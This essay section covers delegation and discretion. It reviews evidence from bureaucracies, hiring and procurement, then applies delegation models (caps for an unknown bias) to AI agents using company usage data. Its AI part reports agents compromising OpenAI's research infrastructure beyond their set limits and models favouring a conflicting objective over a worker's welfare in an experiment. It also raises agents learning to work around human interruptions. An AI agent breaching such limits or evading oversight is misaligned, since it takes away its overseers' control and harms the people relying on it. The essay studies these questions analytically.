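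The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with 14% higher project completion, and the same increase in performance-based management with 12% lower completion. Another draft of the research gives 18% for autonomy and 14% for performance-based management, so the direction of these associations is better established than their size. Of the projects studied, 38% had never started and only 31% were complete.

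These figures do not show that autonomy caused the difference. Ministers may give more freedom to organisations that already complete their projects, and may monitor troubled projects more closely. The two management styles are also positively correlated (0.4 to 0.5), so estimates of their separate effects rely on organisations that have a lot of one and little of the other, which may be unusual in other ways.

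*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams 2018) repeats the analysis in Ghana, using progress reports on 3,600 projects. Completion was again higher where officials had more autonomy and lower where they faced more incentives and monitoring. This makes the Nigerian result less likely to be due to chance, but neither study establishes whether these management practices caused the differences in completion.

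Foreign aid offers some support for the uncertainty principle. Aid agencies with more autonomy tend to have more successful projects, and the advantage is larger in fragile states and for work whose results outsiders can't easily observe. Head office presumably knows least about what to do in those cases.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The strongest evidence of people using discretion badly comes from private companies. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple, repetitive jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the best. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

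After a workplace introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter to the firms because the median worker left after only 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. A manager might have a good reason, such as an impressive interview. But among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose job tenure was 6% to 7% shorter. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 26% in workplaces with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

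A possible innocent explanation is that the green applicants turned the job down. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who had to settle for her second choice would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result also held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers are less likely to have had to settle.

They also checked individual decisions by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, although that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when managers had first chosen a red applicant. The greens they had passed over stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows 12% longer.

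The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions had hired faster workers. So they had no evidence that these managers were accepting shorter job tenure in exchange for higher productivity.

Many of the exceptions were therefore bad decisions, but the study can't show whether bias or error caused them. In the model Hoffman and colleagues use, a manager gives some weight to a quality that is worth nothing to the firm. This could be a hobby she shares with the applicant, or a confident manner she mistakes for ability. Both have the same effect on whom she hires, but telling her how her past hires turned out would probably correct only the mistake.

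The study also does not show that the firms should ban exceptions, because it compares managers who overruled the test often with those who did so less, and some managers may know things that the test misses. An intermediate policy would limit how many exceptions each manager can make. In theoretical work that followed the study, Alexander Frankel found conditions under which such a limit is the best policy. The limit resembles Holmström's cap, but it restricts how often the manager can depart from the recommendation instead of how far. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be worth more when the job is complex or involves teamwork.

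### Contracts just below the limit in Hungary

In public procurement, officials have a more obvious reason to choose badly, because they may have friends among the bidders. In 2011, Hungary stopped requiring open auctions for contracts expected to be worth less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Below that limit, a public body could choose which firms to invite, as long as it invited at least three. Before the reform, about 3.5% of contracts went through procedures of this kind, and afterwards more than half did.

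The public body itself estimates a contract's value before choosing a procedure. Szucs (2017) found in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* that, after the reform, an unusually large number of estimates fell just below 25 million forints. Buyers were apparently adjusting the contracts to avoid an auction.

This makes a simple comparison misleading. Contracts just below the limit cost 9% more, relative to the estimate, than those just above it, and they went to firms that were about 32% less productive. But the buyers who had arranged to be below the limit might have made poor choices under any procedure. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to correct for this, and estimated that discretion itself raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the productivity of the winning firms by 10% to 12%. By these estimates, most of the 32% gap was due to differences between the buyers who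 sought discretion and those who didn't.

In the 2017 estimates, buyers would also give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to get under the limit and avoid an auction when one of the bidders had ties to the governing party. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), likewise finds that discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors and benefited firms connected to the governing party.

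This is better evidence of bias than the hiring study provides. A buyer who was merely incompetent might avoid auctions because they are a lot of work, but he would have no particular reason to avoid them when a connected firm was bidding. Incompetence may still explain part of the higher prices.

In Szucs's simulations, allowing some discretion was better than allowing none, and the best limit was about 6 million forints, roughly a quarter of the actual one. Under a low limit, the buyers who most want to avoid auctions have to keep their contracts small to do so. These buyers are also the least efficient, so when they spend less public money, average productivity can rise, even though discretion makes each of their contracts worse.

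When Italy raised its limit for negotiated public works contracts from €500,000 to €1 million in 2011, more contracts went to firms with local politicians among their managers or shareholders. When the Czech Republic reduced officials' discretion over construction contracts, prices fell, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms, where favouritism was most likely.

Unlike some other studies of procurement, *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo, 2018) did not find that discretion does harm. Italian buyers with more discretion hired the same firms again more often, but the results were no worse and may have been better. Rehiring a firm can be a favour to a friend, but it can also be a sensible reward for doing the last job well.

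*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, by Francesco Decarolis, Raymond Fisman, Paolo Pinotti and Silvia Vannutelli, has more direct evidence of dishonesty, from confidential Italian records of firms and officials that the authorities had investigated for corruption. A large increase in discretionary procedures led to only a minimal increase in contracts won by firms under investigation. Discretion was associated with corruption only when officials invited fewer bidders than the rules required, or judged bids by subjective criteria instead of the lowest price. A government could restrict those two practices without reducing officials' discretion in other ways.

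### Dishonest buyers and careless ones

Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti separated bias from incompetence in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009). Some Italian public bodies paid far more than others for the same standard goods. Bandiera and colleagues call it active waste when an official overpays because he gets something out of it, such as a bribe, and passive waste when he is bad at buying things or has no reason to try.

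Italy has a central purchasing agency that negotiates fixed prices for certain goods, and public bodies can use its deals or buy for themselves. An official who takes bribes has a reason to avoid these deals, because he can't arrange a bribe with the supplier. A careless official has a reason to use them, because they save money and trouble. "Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending" compares what public bodies did when a deal was available and when it wasn't, and estimates that 83% of the waste was passive, meaning that officials gained nothing from it.

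The standard delegation models don't explain most of this waste, because their agents always know the right decision and depart from it on purpose. A careless buyer doesn't want to pay more, so a minister would do better to give him a price list than to impose a tight cap.

The estimate covers purchases in one country of standard goods, for which overpaying is easy to spot. Favouritism may account for more of the waste in government purchases such as bridges or computer systems, which have no obvious market price.

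### Do officials learn more when they have influence?

A procurement officer who is given more discretion can put more time into the job immediately, but expertise takes years to develop, and nobody has randomly assigned officials to careers with more or less discretion. The evidence on whether discretion leads officials to develop expertise therefore comes from surveys and personnel records, mostly from the US federal government.

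Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) comes closest to testing Gailmard and Patty's claim that officials learn their subject in order to influence policy. He used a 2014 survey of federal executives to study the effects of political appointees taking influence away from career staff. When the two groups disagreed about policy, this kind of politicisation was associated with career executives being more likely to leave and less willing to work hard and invest in expertise.

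Disagreement matters because an official who agrees with the appointees can expect good policy from them even if they ignore him.

But the survey relied on people's reports of their own plans and efforts, and officials who say they will leave often don't. It also missed those who had already left. Causation may also be reversed, because appointees have good reason to bypass executives who have stopped keeping up with their subject.

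In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records to follow the careers of millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views were far from the new president's.

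Some executives just below those who left seemed to stay longer than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they hoped to fill the vacancies. If so, losing senior people may do less damage than one would expect from the number of departures, since a deputy who stays for the top job has usually spent years learning about it.

Bolton and colleagues compared the politics of agencies rather than individual officials, so they can't tell whether those who left were moderates, as Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of resignation predicts, or the president's strongest opponents. The records also don't show what the departing officials knew.

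### Officials who disagree with the president

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party of individual officials. They found that political appointees came and went with the president's party, but they found no such cycle in the civil service.

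This seems to contradict Bolton and colleagues, but senior executives are only a small part of the civil service. A rise in departures among a few thousand people near the top would barely change the departure rate for the whole workforce, though it could matter a lot for policy.

Most civil servants stay when the president changes, so many work under a president they probably didn't vote for. To see how this affected procurement officers' work, Spenkuch and colleagues compared contracts overseen by the same officer under presidents of different parties. Contracts had more delays and larger cost overruns when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. In an earlier version of the study, the increase in overruns was 8% of the average overrun, which would be $8,000 if the average were $100,000.

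Comparing the same officer's results before and after a change of administration largely rules out incompetence as an explanation. His ability to manage a contract stays the same, so the change in his results must come from something about working for an administration of the other party. No other study described here separates differences in aims from differences in ability as cleanly.

The officers differed, however, from the official in the flood example, who overbuilds on purpose. Spenkuch and colleagues think the officers became less motivated. A cap would not improve their motivation and might reduce it further.

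The finding gives a president some reason to prefer allies, as the selection version of the ally principle says, but replacing the officers who disagree with him would have its own drawback. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco studied Brazilian towns, where a new mayor can replace many of the staff. They compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. A change of party led to more staff being replaced in town-run schools, and test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Local schools that the town did not run were unaffected.

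### Schedule Policy/Career and the departures of 2025

The US government has since begun to change the job protections that kept most civil servants in place between 1997 and 2019. In October 2020, President Trump created a category called Schedule F for career officials who influence policy. President Biden abolished it in January 2021, before agencies had made much use of it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in this category keep their career status but lose most of their rights to contest a dismissal, including the right to appeal to an independent board.

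The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce. Its final rule, issued in February 2026, took effect in March. The President must still order each group of posts into the new category. The rule forbids dismissals for political reasons but largely leaves agencies to enforce that ban themselves. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

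The administration argues that officials with influence over policy should answer to an elected president, and that the old procedures made it too hard to remove those who performed badly or obstructed his decisions. This concern covers both incompetence and bias, and the new category makes it easier for an agency to dismiss an official for either. Spenkuch and colleagues' results give the administration's case some support. But the category covers exactly the posts where, according to Gailmard and Patty, people become experts because they have both secure tenure and influence over policy.

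Far more people left the government in 2025 than the new category would cover. About 154,000 accepted an offer to resign in return for several months of paid leave. In November 2025, Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. In January 2026, the journal *Science* reported that more than 10,000 of those who left in 2025 had doctorates in science, engineering, health or related subjects, about 14% of the employees with such doctorates at the end of 2024.

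These departures can't show how Schedule Policy/Career affects expertise, because they happened before the rule took effect. People also left for different reasons. Some accepted money to leave, some lost their jobs when the administration closed their agencies or cut staff, and others may have expected to lose their influence or their protection. These causes have separate effects in Gailmard and Patty's model, but a headcount doesn't distinguish between them.

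A doctorate is also a poor measure of the relationship-specific expertise in their model. A chemist who leaves the Environmental Protection Agency can use most of her training elsewhere. Someone who has spent 15 years learning how one payment system works has relationship-specific expertise but may not have a degree.

Surveys like the one Richardson used could show whether the officials who remain are still investing in their jobs. But the Office of Personnel Management cancelled its annual survey of federal employees in 2025, so it has no survey data for the year in which the most people left.

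## AI agents: models of delegation and the record of deployed systems

People now delegate to AI systems as well as to officials and managers. An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or placing orders. A programmer who lets an agent edit files without having to approve each change is delegating decisions, as the minister does when she lets her official choose the height of the barrier. The minister knows her official's bias, but nobody knows an AI system's bias in the same way, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than from line-by-line choices by its developers. Recent theory therefore drops the assumption that the principal knows the bias b.

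### One cap for an unknown bias

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the set-up of the flood example, with an AI system in place of the official. The system learns the state exactly and would choose an action that is too high by b. The principal knows only how likely each value of b is. The system doesn't need to have desires for the model to apply, because a system that reliably overbuilds by 0.1 already behaves as if it preferred taller barriers.

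Suppose training has left the minister's system with a bias of either 0.1 or 0.3, which she thinks equally likely. If she knew the bias, she would set the cap at 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and at 0.7 for a bias of 0.3. She could ask the system for its bias and set the cap to match, but a system with a bias of 0.3 would do better under the higher cap, so it would report 0.1. To get honest answers, she would have to offer looser limits to the more biased system, which is the opposite of what she wants. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of limits.

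When the minister knows the bias, raising the cap c slightly changes her loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². When she doesn't, she averages this rate over the possible biases, and the best cap makes the average zero:

$$(1-c)^2=\mathbb{E}[b^2].$$

The squared gap between the cap and the highest state therefore equals the average squared bias. Here the average squared bias is 0.05, so the best cap is about 0.78. Her expected loss is

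$$\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]^{3/2}-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[b^3],$$

or about 0.033. For a known bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.80 and the loss 0.029. Only about half of the difference comes from her ignorance. If she could learn the bias each time and adjust the cap, she would still lose 0.031 on average, because a bias of 0.3 does more extra harm than a bias of 0.1 saves.

The formula holds as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap. Because it squares the bias, large values affect the cap a lot even when they are unlikely. A minister who is sure that the bias is 0.1 sets the cap at 0.90. If she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is 0.6 instead, the average squared bias nearly triples and the best cap falls to 0.83. The best cap therefore depends heavily on her estimate of a rare case, about which she probably has the least data.

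### Average bias and certainty about it

A developer can try to make a system less biased on average or to be more certain about what its bias is. Bergemann and colleagues call this certainty interpretability, after the research that tries to understand how AI models work inside. If the system has full discretion, the loss is the squared average bias plus the variance of the bias, so removing a given amount of variance reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the average bias is. With the best cap, it reduces the loss more when the average bias is small.

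| Average bias | Best cap and loss if the bias is certain | Best cap and loss if it is 0.1 higher or lower, with equal chance | Gain from removing the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.0087 | 0.86, 0.0154 | 0.0068 |
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.0293 | 0.78, 0.0332 | 0.0039 |
| 0.3 | 0.70, 0.0540 | 0.68, 0.0549 | 0.0009 |
| 0.4 | 0.60, 0.0747 | 0.59, 0.0726 | −0.0021 |

With full discretion, the gain from certainty about the system's bias would be 0.01 in every row. With a cap, the gain is larger when the average bias is small, because the system then gets a high cap and can do more harm if its bias turns out to be larger than expected. When the average bias is large, the cap already restrains the system. Reducing the average bias and removing uncertainty about the bias therefore each make the other more valuable.

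In the last row, the minister prefers a system whose bias might be 0.3 or 0.5 to one whose bias is certainly 0.4. If the bias turns out to be 0.5, the cap limits the damage, and if it turns out to be 0.3, she benefits from the better choices the system makes below the cap. She would still gain from a test that told her which bias the system had, because she could set the cap accordingly and lose 0.069 on average instead of 0.073.

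The cap also affects which system a developer should build. In one numerical example, further training lowers the average bias but makes the remaining bias harder to predict. A developer who will give the system full discretion should stop training when the average bias is about 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.11. One who will use the best cap should continue until the average is about 0.28, even though the standard deviation rises to 0.20.

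Voters face a similar problem with politicians. Laussel and Long consider a politician who may lean either way but is unbiased on average. The best policy for the median voter varies by up to ε on either side of its average, and the politician's bias varies by up to β on either side of zero, where β is smaller than ε. If both are uniformly distributed, the constitution should let the politician move policy by up to ε − β/2 in either direction. When ε is 2, for example, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1.25.

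Laussel and Long use the term "bias-uncertainty principle" for the idea that a principal should give an agent less discretion when she knows less about the agent. Under the ordinary uncertainty principle, she should give more discretion when she knows less about the state. The two can conflict when somebody uses a new AI system on an unfamiliar problem, because she is then uncertain about both the system and the problem.

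Their result also shows that an average bias of zero isn't enough to justify full discretion. A politician who wants to spend more on defence than the median voter would ever want must be biased, so a limit that stops him is worth having. Since an amendment in 2009, Germany's constitution has limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of national income, except in emergencies.

### Alignment, accuracy and reach

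In Bergemann and colleagues' delegation model, the system always knows the right height. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows for an agent that may be wrong. Whether to delegate then depends on the agent's alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's), its accuracy, and its reach (the problems and options it has access to).

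In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside or leave it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. If she lets Bob decide, he can first rule out one of the wrong values. If he shared her aims, he would earn her 2.33 on average, because he would leave the box shut when only −5 and 3 remained. But half the time he acts as if opening the box were worth 4 more than it is to her, and half the time as if it were worth 3 less. His choices then earn her only 1.92 on average. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

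In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. On her own, Alice would leave it shut because its average value is negative. Bob can again rule out one value, but he cares about the square root of each gain or loss, so a $400 loss matters only four times as much to him as a $25 gain. An agent with Alice's aims and Bob's information would earn her about $29 a box, and Bob earns her about $23. She should delegate to him even though his misalignment costs her about $6 a box.

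Herrmann and colleagues add a fixed fee of $50 for Bob's help and conclude that Alice should still delegate. That can't be right, since she would pay $50 for choices worth $23. Their scoring method gives Bob credit for leaving a bad box shut. It also subtracts the fee from the contents of every box, so a higher fee makes the boxes he rejects look worse and increases his credit. The example supports delegation only if the fee is below $23.

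Reach, meaning the set of options a person has access to, can matter even when two people have the same aims and beliefs. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 to her if she opens only those worth opening. Bob can open the same three and two better ones, for an average of 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 each time. But an agent with greater reach may also have options that are much worse for the principal than anything she could do herself.

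In the framework's main theorem, Herrmann and colleagues prove that it makes sense for a principal to be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would agree with the agent's ranking of any two options once she knew its beliefs and aims. If she would still rank some pair differently, she would rather make that choice herself.

This condition is strict, as the flood example shows. If the river needs a barrier of 0.5 and the only choices are 0.5 and 0.6, an official with a bias of 0.1 wrongly picks 0.6. So the minister should not delegate every conceivable decision to him, although she does much better by letting him choose from the whole range than by guessing.

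Delegating a narrower class of decisions requires much less agreement between principal and agent. Suppose the only decisions are bets on rain, and a cautious forecaster says 60% on days when it certainly will rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't. A principal who would otherwise put the chance at 50% should let him handle every bet. She would still disagree with some of his choices, for example if he said 60% and turned down a bet worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 90%.

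The theorem is therefore a weaker argument against broad automation than it may seem. Someone who hands over a large class of decisions only needs the agent to do better on average over the decisions likely to arise, not on every conceivable one. Herrmann and colleagues use this standard in the rest of their framework. But those decisions are hard to predict, particularly when the agent's reach leads to situations the principal has never faced.

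### How much users let agents do

Much of the evidence on how people delegate to AI agents comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the data come from Claude Code, a programming agent that asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings.

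New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users being more likely to let the agent work without approving each action, and to step in when something goes wrong.

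This fits the bias-uncertainty principle, since someone who has watched an agent for hundreds of sessions can better predict what it will do. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's trust had grown. Some users may also have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken time to find the setting.

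The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. This increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that one Claude model of the time could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

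The two figures measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's estimate refers to how long a person would need for a task, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. The model also succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time, so a user might reasonably refuse to leave an agent alone with one. Some users may be keeping authority they would do better to give up, as many subjects did in the laboratory experiments, but turn lengths can't show this.

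Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The uncertainty principle predicts less human involvement in complex tasks, because the principal usually knows least about them. Anthropic suggests more ordinary reasons, such as the difficulty of approving every step of a long task.

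About 80% of these actions came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. So most of the delegation in this sample left the user able to undo what the agent had done. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easier than in medicine or finance.

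These figures have important limits because Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Anthropic also couldn't see checks its customers made later, so the true amount of human involvement may be higher.

### When an agent should ask

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

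The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. Claude also classified these reasons. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should.

The official in the flood example knows exactly which barrier the minister would want, so he has no reason to ask her. An AI agent often lacks this information about its user. Suppose a system has no bias but can't determine whether the minister wants the barrier to match the river or to be 0.2 higher, to allow for a road along the top. If it assigns the two equal probability and has to act without asking, it should add 0.1. It will then be wrong by 0.1 either way, and she will lose 0.01, as much as she would lose by delegating to a fully informed official with a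 bias of 0.1. If it asks, she loses only the time it takes to answer, so it should ask if she values that time at less than 0.01.

Here the principal has the missing information and wants the agent to have it, so the cheap-talk problem does not arise. It can return when the agent offers her a choice between approaches, because the agent decides which ones to mention and how to describe them. A biased agent could therefore influence her decision while appearing to leave it to her.

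### What AI companies let agents do

AI companies also use agents in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in mid-August for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had done less work than the staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

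The amount of work the agents did is a poor measure of how much authority they had. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at what the agents could do without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code to run a finished model. A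 research manager might sensibly let an agent monitor training overnight but still check every line of code that the same agent writes.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that, by Google's own figures, the AI-generated share of its new code rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers have formal authority because they can reject the code. Whether they also have real authority depends on how carefully they read it and how often they reject it, and the 75% figure doesn't measure either.

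Delegating more work doesn't always produce more of what the principal wants. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents significantly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software the firms released. One likely explanation is that people still have to review the code, so writing it faster only lengthens the queue for review. If so, giving agents more discretion would help firms only if the agents made few enough mistakes that the firms could check less of their work.

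### Whether agents' aims differ from their users'

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a computing service that it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release.

In Holmström's model, the official can never exceed the cap, so such an event cannot occur. The incident shows that AI agents can break the limits a principal sets. It is weaker evidence that the agents had aims of their own, because an agent might also break a limit by mistake or because doing so was the easiest way to finish its task.

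Experiments can separate these possibilities better, since the researchers decide what the agent should be trying to do. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had five AI models choose how much a worker should work. Each option listed the worker's weekly hours, after-tax income, fatigue and unmet needs, and an overall score for how good it was for the worker. The researchers ran the experiment 4,500 times with different instructions, workers and taxes.

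When instructed to serve the worker, the models chose the highest-scoring option every time. When the instructions added a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose the best option for the worker. GLM mostly chose too little work, a small GPT model mostly chose too much, and Qwen often erred in both directions. The errors also depended on the worker's income. When the small GPT model and Qwen chose too much work, it was mostly for low earners.

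The researchers had created the conflict themselves, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. They do show that a single number, b, can describe an AI's bias poorly. The minister's cap works because her official always wants a taller barrier than she does. If a system overbuilt on some rivers and underbuilt on others, she would also need a floor, and she would have to find out where it made each error.

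Zhang and colleagues also found that the models agreed much less with the intended ranking when they had to calculate the score from a formula, and hardly at all when they had only the basic facts. A user who saw only the final choice could easily mistake such an error for a difference in aims. Showing the score more clearly might correct a calculation error but would not remove a conflicting objective.

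### How far an AI agent resembles an official

The assumption that the agent knows more holds for only some tasks. An AI agent can read a large codebase faster than its user, but the user may know things that are not in the code. In Anthropic's data, 32% of user interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent.

For many tasks, lack of knowledge may still matter more than bias. Suppose an unbiased AI system finds the right barrier height 46% of the time and otherwise knows no more than the minister. If she lets it decide, she loses 0.045 on average, more than the 0.040 she would lose with a fully informed official whose bias is 0.2. If the system found the right height 79% of the time, she would lose about 0.018. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's success rates measure something different, but it suggests that as agents find the right answer more often,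 any difference in aims accounts for a larger share of the remaining loss.

It is reasonable to assume that AI agents' aims differ somewhat from their principals', but not that the bias is known and constant. Bergemann and colleagues' cap allows for uncertainty about the size of the bias, although the minister still has to know how likely each size is. They also assume that the bias is never downward and doesn't depend on the state, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption will often be wrong.

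On the other hand, an AI's bias is easier to change than an official's. In most delegation models, the principal has to accept the agent's aims as they are. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) studies a principal who can pay to shift them, for example through training or stricter internal controls. The agent chooses between two actions, and the principal should either leave its aims alone or shift them just enough to change its choice, since any further shift would be wasted. This assumes she knows how far each intervention will shift the agent's aims. An AI developer can't be sure what retraining a model will do. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, training lowers the average bias but makes the remaining bias less predictable.

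Commitment also works differently with AI agents. Dessein's case for delegation depends on the principal's promise not to take the decision back, because an official who expects her to interfere will distort what he proposes. Users of Claude Code interrupt it whenever they like, and OpenAI shut down a whole service when it found a problem. If an agent doesn't change its behaviour in anticipation, the power to intervene helps the principal and its only drawback is the time it takes. If agents learned to anticipate interruptions and work around them, the principal would face the same problem as the minister. We can't tell from the usage figures whether any agents do this.

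The developer is a principal too. Anthropic set Claude Code to ask for approval by default but let users turn this off. This is similar to Liang's model, in which a senior official decides how much of his authority to delegate to a junior. A user in a hurry may delegate more than the developer would like, and the developer can prevent this only by limiting what users can delegate.

Gailmard and Patty's account of discretion as a reward for acquiring expertise hardly applies to AI agents. Their zealot bears the cost of learning himself, whereas an AI's developer pays for its training. The AI has no outside wage to give up and can't resign, so the model's measures on pay and tenure don't apply to it either. A principal therefore has no reason to give an AI agent more discretion than she needs to make good use of its knowledge. In the example where the legislature might promise a zealot a window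 of 0.8 to persuade him to learn, it could give an AI with the same aims the ordinary window of 0.7.

A developer can train an AI system to be an expert whether or not it has an agenda, which removes one obstacle to neutral competence. In Gailmard and Patty's model, slackers have no agenda but never become experts. The developer still has to make sure that training has not given the system an agenda.

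Aghion and Tirole's argument about effort also needs changing for AI agents. Their subordinate studies less when his boss may overrule him, but the user of an AI agent can pay for more computing time. The people around the agent may make less effort instead. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests in an internal channel for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding question-and-answer sessions for them. This saves the experts' time, but it may mean that fewer researchers learn how the systems work.

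For those people, discretion can still be a reward for expertise. An engineer who spends the day approving an agent's decisions might invest less in expertise, like the sidelined federal executives in Richardson's survey, but somebody has to know the subject well enough to notice when the agent is wrong.
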